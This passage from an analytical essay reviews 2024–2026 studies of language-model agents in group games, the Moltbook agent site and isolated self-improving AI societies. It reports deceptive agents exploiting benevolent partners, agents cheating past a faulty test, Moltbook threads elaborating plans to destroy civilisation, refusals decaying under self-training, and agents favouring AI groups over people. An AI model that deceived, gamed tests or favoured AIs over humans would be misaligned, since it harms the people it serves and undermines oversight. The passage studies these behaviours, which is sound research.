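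Messages can also protect an agent that cheats. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) assigned neutral, benevolent or deceptive characters to a small model, Gemma 3 12B. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the study reversed 10% of choices at random, so an agent could not tell its partner's accidental cheating from deliberate cheating. If the agents could exchange messages, one that had cheated by accident could explain itself, and its partner could believe it. Neutral agents that had fallen into cheating each other returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

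Belief did more harm in a game with four players. In each round, agents either harvested apples or did the cleaning, which earned nothing but kept up the supply of apples. The table shows average payoffs per round for one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 7.13 | 3.76 |
| Each benevolent agent | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| Whole group | 11.27 | 10.18 |

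The deceptive agent reassured the others and kept harvesting while they cleaned. A victim in the two-player game can stop cooperating with a liar, but the three cleaners in the shared orchard cannot withhold apples from one agent without letting the whole supply decline. The group's total rose, so anyone who monitored only that figure would have concluded that messages were good for everybody.

More capable models also use messages for both cooperation and aggression. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages reduced war overall. GPT-5 used them in some games to propose rules that would prevent surprise attacks, and in others to announce that it was about to attack.

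### Whether the agents punish one another

The community Waser describes can keep an AGI honest only if its members are willing to punish the AGI. Students in the public goods experiments were willing to punish one another, but language models are much less consistent about doing so.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added punishment to a similar game. The agents' contributions fell slightly, whereas punishment had raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Agents often punished the members who contributed more, although the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish those who contributed less. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that were punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next.

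Some groups cooperated well with little punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let seven agents choose in each round whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people in a comparable experiment, but it gave out about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, while people gave out 166. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens. Both models are now old, so the result is mainly useful as a warning that better reasoning may not bring better cooperation.

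Other early results also depended on the model and the penalty. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), punishment somewhat helped groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and badly hurt groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over when the model set the penalties itself, but large fixed penalties made all the agents cooperate. Agents also seem reluctant to invent a system in which members punish one another at a loss to themselves. In 30 runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about their own rules but never proposed such a system, and left penalties to an administrator.

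None of these findings is very robust. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve openly available models in several such games. In the public goods game, most models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did by the end. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Designers should not assume that AGIs will spontaneously keep each other honest.

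### Moltbook and the closed society

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) gathered about 232,000 posts from its first twelve days. People were involved throughout, so the posts are not a natural experiment in what AIs do when left to themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that people cannot post on the site directly and instead act through their AI assistants, so a post calling for a revolt may have begun as somebody's instruction.

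Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, describe some alarming threads. Agents joined an invented lobster religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some added details to the plan and called this hypothetical analysis. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how common they were or test what the same agents would have written alone. *Agents in the Wild* describes an "illusion of sociality" on Moltbook, in which agents produce far more social activity than social substance, so an agent that says it has joined a religion may just be continuing the thread.

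Wang, Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a society of AIs cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. In their model, agents produce a batch of text in each round and then train only on that batch. Suppose that refusals of one rare kind of dangerous request make up 1 in 1,000 of the texts the agents produce, and that each batch contains 1,000 texts. The chance that a batch contains no such refusal is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Training on that batch would do nothing to directly maintain the refusals. The researchers assume that the refusals then become rarer on average, which makes them more likely to be missing from the next batch.

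The proof depends mostly on that assumption. Its more general part shows only that an isolated society cannot gain information about human values, so the society could still keep all the information it has. Lasting safety is impossible according to the paper's summary, but the formal conclusion is that isolated societies *typically* get worse. The agents in the model also train on whatever their society produces and selects, without checking whether the result would serve their current values. An agent like the realistic one described by Everitt and colleagues might notice that its refusals were becoming rare and practise refusing.

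In measurements separate from both the theory and Moltbook, Wang, Li and colleagues found that agents based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, became easier to trick into harmful answers and less truthful over 20 rounds of self-improvement. In a version trained by reward, the average harmfulness of the agents' answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Wang, Li and colleagues did not run a matching society that received outside correction, so they cannot show that isolation caused the decline. The version trained by reward was also hardly a society, because it had only one agent that set questions and another that answered them. Shao and colleagues found similar losses in single agents that revised themselves.

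### Groups without sympathy or people

Whether a group restrained or corrupted its members depended largely on what they saw before they decided. An honest example or an early warning reduced cheating, and messages helped honest partners recover from a misunderstanding. Cheating spread quickly when it was approved, and the benefits of lying also spread quickly when nobody could exclude the liar. The Claude models in the two cheating experiments did not cheat whichever group they were in, so a member's own dispositions could still outweigh the group's influence.

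These agents are language models with no built-in affective empathy, so a brain-like AGI might behave differently in a group. Sympathy for the customer who would receive the broken code could stop it from cheating, but it could also sympathize with a struggling teammate and share the cheat with them, much as Batson's participants moved Sheri ahead of other children. Approval Reward could also make cheating more likely if the AGI admired teammates who cheated.

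None of the groups was a mixed society of AIs and people. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters. When agents had to give something up to share points, a group label alone did little to make them favour their own group, but they did favour it after watching its members favour each other. An individual's good reputation could override this favouritism. AGIs that mostly watched one another cooperate might therefore come to favour AGIs over people, except for people they knew to be trustworthy.

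No person took part in the cheating experiments, but half of Ozer and colleagues' teams were told that a human auditor would review their chat. The researchers expected this to make agents talk less about their tasks, which the instructions forbade. Instead, the share of agents that did so rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, and most of the messages pointed out the faulty test. Cheating was also a little lower in these teams, though the researchers had not planned to test that. The agents seem to have treated the auditor as someone to report to, but no auditor ever replied. The two Claude models likewise reported the cheating teammate in about nine out of ten of their final reports, and nobody acted on those either. In an ordinary office, someone could have read the first report and corrected the test, and the other agents would have had no reason to cheat.
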